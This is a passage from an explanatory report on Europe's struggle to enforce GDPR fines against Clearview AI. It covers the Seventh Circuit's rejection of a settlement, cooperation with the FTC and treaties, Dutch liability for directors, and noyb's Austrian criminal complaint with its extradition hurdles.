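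However, the claimants have not won much money. Their federal class action led to a settlement that would have given them a stake in Clearview, put at 23%, instead of cash. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw the settlement out. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, the judges held that someone representing the nationwide class should have agreed to the deal before the lower court approved it, given its comparatively "meager" benefits. Bilyk (2026) reported in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* that the judges also thought the deal was designed largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a big payday.

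The ruling left the class without a settlement six years after the litigation began. It does not affect the 2022 settlement with the ACLU over the Illinois filters. So far, the American cases have done more to change what Clearview does than to make it pay. Clearview offered shares to settle a lawsuit, so it may not have €95.7 million to pay European regulators, even if an American court ordered it to.

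### The Namur study and the case for a treaty

European regulators had warning of these problems. In 2021, before any EU authority had fined Clearview, researchers at the University of Namur in Belgium studied how authorities could enforce the GDPR against companies that fall under Article 3(2) but have no establishment in Europe. The EDPB commissioned the research, though the views are the researchers' own, and published it on 13 April 2023 as *Study on the enforcement of GDPR obligations against entities*.

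According to Solomon's summary, the study's researchers warned that GDPR fines might be unenforceable abroad because many countries, including the United States, regard them as matters of public law. Normally, only a treaty would make them enforceable there. The researchers called for stronger international cooperation. In the meantime, they suggested that European regulators could make formal agreements with their counterparts elsewhere, and that governments could treat serious GDPR violations like cross-border crimes.

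The second suggestion makes some legal sense, because the EU and the United States already have an agreement on mutual assistance in criminal matters. A regulator can use the agreement only if it expects its investigation to lead to a prosecution or a referral to prosecutors, so an ordinary GDPR fine does not qualify.

Kastlová objects that the study's discussion of investigations abroad overlooks the main issue, which is whether the foreign state consents. She also says it is "misleading" for the study to suggest that the American "act of state" doctrine might help European authorities. Under that doctrine, American courts don't question what a foreign government has done within its own borders, but the doctrine gives them no reason to collect that government's fines in New York.

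No existing treaty solves this enforcement problem. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 helps countries enforce one another's civil judgments, but the United States had signed but not ratified it when Kastlová wrote in April 2024. Ratification would not help enforce the fines, because the convention excludes administrative matters. It also excludes "privacy", which might rule out damages awards too.

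Kouvakas concludes from the Clearview case that the GDPR needs better enforcement. Kastlová's analysis could instead support the conclusion that legislators made the law too broad. She considers Article 3(2) reasonable as policy but doubtful under international law, because it can cover a foreign company whose conduct has no "substantial effect" in Europe. She argues that unenforceable rules may damage the law's credibility, and that legislators should have considered this before leaving regulators to deal with it.

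Her doubts about international law seem weaker for Clearview than for a small website. The CNIL believed that the company held facial images of several million people in France, which is a substantial effect by most standards. French legislators have moved in the opposite direction from her criticism. According to EAPIL, they extended France's data protection law to foreign companies that merely aggregate data, which a narrow reading of Article 3(2) would leave out. The change may settle some arguments about scope in French courts, but it won't help the CNIL collect a fine in New York.

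## What regulators and campaign groups have tried since

### Help from the Federal Trade Commission

The French and Italian authorities have both sought help from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. Solomon wrote in April 2025 that the French authority, the CNIL, had "reportedly" approached the FTC, but gave no details of the request.

That same month, Guido Scorza, a commissioner at the Italian Garante, told the news service MLex that he was working with the FTC to notify Clearview officially of its €20 million fine. He suggested that a US judge could then issue an enforcement order compelling the company to cooperate, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*.

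The first half of this plan makes sense, because Italy's consulate in New York got no reply from Clearview, and delivery with an American agency's help would make it harder for the company to claim it never had proper notice. The second half conflicts with the rule that American courts don't enforce foreign fines, even when they are properly served. Scorza may have been thinking of an order to delete data or hand over documents, which would at least not be a fine. He also complained that there was no international convention he could use.

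Kastlová (2026) explains in *Report on international data protection enforcement cooperation* that the US SAFE WEB Act allows the FTC to share information with foreign agencies and investigate on their behalf. The foreign agency must be enforcing a law against practices "substantially similar" to those that the FTC's own laws prohibit. The FTC also considers reciprocity, the public interest and the risk of harm to a significant number of people.

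Italy could easily show that Clearview affects many people. It would be harder to show that the company's violations resemble those the FTC handles, because the FTC mostly polices unfair and deceptive practices, and no general federal law requires a company to have a legal ground before it handles someone's data. The SAFE WEB Act wouldn't let the FTC collect Italian fines, but if the FTC agreed to act, it could compel Clearview to produce documents and testimony. That would be useful, since nobody in Europe has been able to check what the company still holds.

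The FTC has made further promises to European authorities under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, including to prioritize cases they refer. But the framework covers only American companies that sign up to its privacy principles to receive data from the EU. Clearview copies its photographs from the open web and denies that EU law applies to it, so it has little reason to join.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than the law. Solomon notes that the Trump administration has treated foreign penalties on American technology companies as unfair, and that Clearview had reportedly won $9 million in US government contracts. If the FTC helped the European regulators, it would be acting against a government contractor in support of fines the administration opposes. Neither the CNIL nor the Garante appears to have announced any result.

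### Agreements with other countries

The convention Scorza wanted is also the main long-term remedy in Kastlová's report, which the EDPB published in February 2026. The report gives her own views, not the EDPB's, and deals mainly with "adequate" countries, whose data protection the European Commission has found essentially equivalent to the EU's. The United States has this status only for companies in the Data Privacy Framework.

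Kastlová drew on answers from 18 data protection authorities in Europe and in countries whose data protection the EU considers adequate. None reported a binding bilateral agreement with a foreign counterpart. Half had formally cooperated with an authority in a third country at most once in the previous five years. About a third wanted help enforcing decisions against companies outside their territory, and almost all of these were European. The EDPB adopted model safeguards for cooperation agreements in 2022, but none of the 18 had used them.

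She recommends that governments negotiate mutual recognition agreements, under which a country would enforce a foreign regulator's decision as if its own regulator had made it. Without them, she writes, authorities are "effectively powerless" against companies with no establishment in their territory. She accepts that this will take a long time and suggests starting with procedures for serving decisions abroad.

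A European treaty on serving administrative documents has existed since 1977, but only ten countries have ratified it. They include Italy and France but not Greece or the United States, so the treaty can't solve the problem the Greek consulate had in New York.

Kastlová's model for better cooperation is competition law, where governments have signed detailed agreements on gathering evidence for one another. Part of that success may not carry over to Clearview's case, because much of the cooperation concerns mergers. Companies that want to merge often help the authorities to get a quick decision, whereas Clearview gains nothing from one.

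Progress has been slow even in competition law. In 2020 the competition authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US agreed on a model for formally requesting help with investigations. Kastlová knew of no publicly reported agreement that any two of them had since based on it.

She also suggests that the European Commission could attach cooperation commitments to its adequacy decisions. This would give the EU some leverage, because an adequacy decision makes it much easier for a country's companies to receive European data. But an agreement with Japan or Canada would not help enforce fines against a company whose assets are in the United States. Neither the EU nor any of the countries that fined Clearview has shown any public sign of negotiating an agreement with Washington to enforce data protection fines. Privacy International also wants more international cooperation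 but says that it "seems in ever shorter supply".

### Dutch action against customers and directors

A regulator doesn't need a treaty to act against organisations on its own territory. When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said that Clearview's conduct "makes using the services of Clearview illegal", as Privacy Laws & Business reported.

Clearview says it has no customers in the Netherlands, so the warning to Dutch organisations has little effect on the company at present. Solomon found that people inside the EU could apparently reach Clearview's tool only through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location.

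At the same time, Wolfsen announced that his authority would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable and fine them "for directing those violations". According to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*, a director must know that the company is violating the GDPR and have the authority to stop it, but fail to do so and consciously accept the violations. The article calls this criminal liability, but Wolfsen was talking about fines from a regulator. Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) reports that the authority was considering the step in case it couldn't collect from the company.

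The authority might easily prove knowledge, because Clearview's chief legal officer publicly dismissed its decision. Collecting the money would be harder, because a Dutch fine against a person in New York is still a foreign fine, and an American court would presumably refuse to enforce it for the same reason. The threat would matter most to a director who owned property in Europe or planned to move there.

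The authority confirmed to Solomon in April 2025 that it was looking into directors' liability, but it doesn't appear to have announced an outcome since. It declined interviews and refused to release documents about its dealings with Clearview, saying that even the file names would reveal too much. The authority has also urged Dutch lawmakers to consider criminal penalties for cases like this one, which suggests it doubts that fines are enough.

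### The criminal complaint in Austria

Austria already has a criminal penalty for some data protection violations. On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. Such a complaint is not a charge. Foo and Marchandon, who covered the complaint for Reuters, got no immediate response from Clearview.

Noyb is based in Vienna, so Austria was an obvious choice. Its regulator had also done the least. According to IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*, the authority's 2023 decision protected only the man who had complained, and noyb's lawyer Felix Mikolasch said at the time that Clearview's processing seemed to be "only considered illegal if you complain". Prosecutors could instead look at what the company does to everyone in the country.

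The lack of an Austrian fine may even help a criminal case there. According to the GDPR's preamble, criminal penalties must not punish someone again for conduct that has already led to an administrative penalty. Clearview could still raise this objection because of its fines elsewhere in the EU, but its managers could not easily do so, since no European authority has fined them.

The GDPR doesn't create crimes itself. Article 84 requires each member state to set "other penalties" for violations, particularly those that don't carry administrative fines under Article 83. The penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but each state decides whether they include prison. Austria provides for prison in section 63 of its Data Protection Act.

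Noyb gives two reasons for turning to criminal law. Prosecutors can act against managers as well as the company, and they can use the full range of criminal procedure, including measures that work across the EU. Data protection authorities can inspect a company's premises, but Clearview has none in Austria. With a court's approval, prosecutors can have suspects arrested, which no data protection authority can do.

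Prosecutors can also ask for American help that a regulator pursuing an ordinary fine can't get. In February 1995, Austria and the United States signed a treaty on mutual legal assistance in criminal matters, which President Clinton sent to the U.S. Senate (1995) for approval that September. Treaties of this kind normally cover collecting evidence, taking testimony and serving documents. An Austrian prosecutor might therefore succeed in delivering papers to Clearview where the Greek and Italian consulates failed.

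### What prosecutors would have to prove

Section 63 covers much less than the GDPR does. The German text in JUSLINE's *Art. 2 § 63 DSG Datenverarbeitung in Gewinn- oder Schädigungsabsicht* requires all of the following:

1. The accused obtained personal data unlawfully, or had access to them only through their work.
2. The accused used the data, made them available to someone else or published them.
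3. The person concerned had an interest in keeping the data secret that deserves protection.
4. The accused meant to enrich themselves or someone else unlawfully, or aimed to violate another person's right to data secrecy.

The maximum sentence is one year in prison or a fine of 720 daily rates, which the court sets according to the offender's means. Section 63 does not apply if another provision punishes the same act more severely.

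To show the first element, prosecutors can cite the regulators' findings that Clearview had no legal ground for collecting the data. A criminal court would still have to decide whether copying a web page that anyone can open counts as obtaining data unlawfully. The second element is easy to show, because Clearview searches its database for police forces and sends them the results.

The interest in secrecy may be the hardest element to prove. Section 1 of the same act rules out such an interest where data are generally available, and Clearview takes its photographs from public pages. Noyb could answer that nobody posts a face template online. But the same data must also have been unlawfully obtained. That is easier to argue for the photographs, because Clearview computes the templates itself and its lawyers could say that it didn't obtain them from anyone.

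A court could avoid this difficulty by deciding that computing a template is a way of obtaining data. Prosecutors might also have a stronger case over photographs that people have since taken offline, if Clearview still has copies, because those are no longer generally available.

Intent would be disputed too. Clearview sells its service, so it plainly wants to make money, but Austrian law also requires that its managers intended the gain to be unlawful. It is enough that they seriously thought this possible and accepted it. They would probably say they believed the GDPR didn't apply to Clearview, and they could point out that a British tribunal overturned the company's fine in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction.

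That defence gets weaker with every decision the managers know about. The failure to serve the fines formally helps Clearview much less here, because what matters is whether its managers knew about them, even if no consulate delivered them.

Austrian criminal law also may not apply to Clearview's managers, who presumably work in the United States. It generally covers acts committed in Austria or acts whose results occur there. Article 3(2) extends the GDPR to foreign companies, but it doesn't extend Austria's criminal code. Prosecutors would have to argue that the violation of people's rights in Austria was a result of the offence. Noyb doesn't discuss this in its statement announcing the complaint.

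### Arrest in Europe and extradition from the United States

Noyb says Clearview's executives could face jail and personal liability, "in particular if traveling to Europe". Austrian police could arrest a manager in Vienna under a domestic order. If the manager were elsewhere in the EU, Austria would need a European arrest warrant, which asks another member state to arrest a person and hand them over.

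Section 63 only just qualifies for a European arrest warrant, because the Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision of 13 June 2002 on the European arrest warrant* (2002) allows a warrant for prosecution only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least 12 months. Austria could also put an alert in the Schengen Information System, a database that police and border guards in most of Europe use. The alert counts as a warrant, so border guards could stop a manager who flew into Frankfurt.

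Germany might still refuse to hand the manager over. For a list of offences that includes "computer-related crime", states must execute a warrant without checking whether the act is also a crime under their own law, but only if the maximum sentence is at least three years. The maximum under section 63 is well below that, so a German court could refuse if it found no equivalent German offence. It could also refuse if the offence took place outside Austria and German law didn't allow prosecution for the same offence committed abroad. Clearview's managers would surely raise both points.

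Max Schrems, noyb's founder, has argued that prosecutors who run cross-border procedures "for stolen bikes" should also do so when someone has stolen the data of billions of people. This is a fair point about priorities, but theft is a crime in every member state, while each state decides for itself how far to criminalise the misuse of personal data.

Section 63 alone looks insufficient for extradition from the United States. The official summary in the U.S. Senate's *Extradition Treaty with Austria* (1998) defines an extraditable offence as one with a maximum sentence of more than one year in both countries, and the maximum under section 63 is exactly one year. The *Protocol to the Extradition Treaty*, which the two countries signed in 2005, changed how they send and authenticate requests but kept this threshold.

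Prosecutors could meet the threshold if they found a more serious offence to charge. Once the United States had granted extradition for that offence, the treaty would let them add the section 63 charge. But the more serious offence would also have to carry more than a year in prison in the United States, and collecting public photographs isn't obviously a crime there. The treaty doesn't oblige either country to extradite its own citizens, although the American government may choose to do so.

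A prosecution would therefore threaten Clearview's managers mainly if they came to Europe, and they can run the company from New York without doing so. But a warrant would restrict where they could travel, whereas the unpaid fines have cost them nothing personally.

### The state of the case

There was no public report by early December 2026 that Austrian prosecutors had opened an investigation, dropped the complaint or charged anyone. The latest dated information about the case is noyb's announcement of 28 October 2025. Prosecutors can work on a complaint for a long time without saying so publicly, so their silence doesn't show that they have rejected it. Vlačihová wrote in June 2026 that Clearview was a test of Europe's means of enforcing the GDPR and that the test was not going well.

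Noyb seems to be alone in trying this. Neither Homo Digitalis nor the Hermes Centre, its partners in the 2021 campaign, appears to have filed a similar complaint. Privacy International mentions the Austrian complaint in its essay but doesn't claim to have taken part.

A complaint in another country might have a better chance. French law, for example, provides for up to five years in prison for collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means. Because the offence is the collection itself, French prosecutors might not have to prove that anyone had an interest in keeping a public photograph secret. The maximum sentence is also well above the 12 months required for a European arrest warrant. Prosecutors would still have to show that French criminal law covers what Clearview does in the United States.
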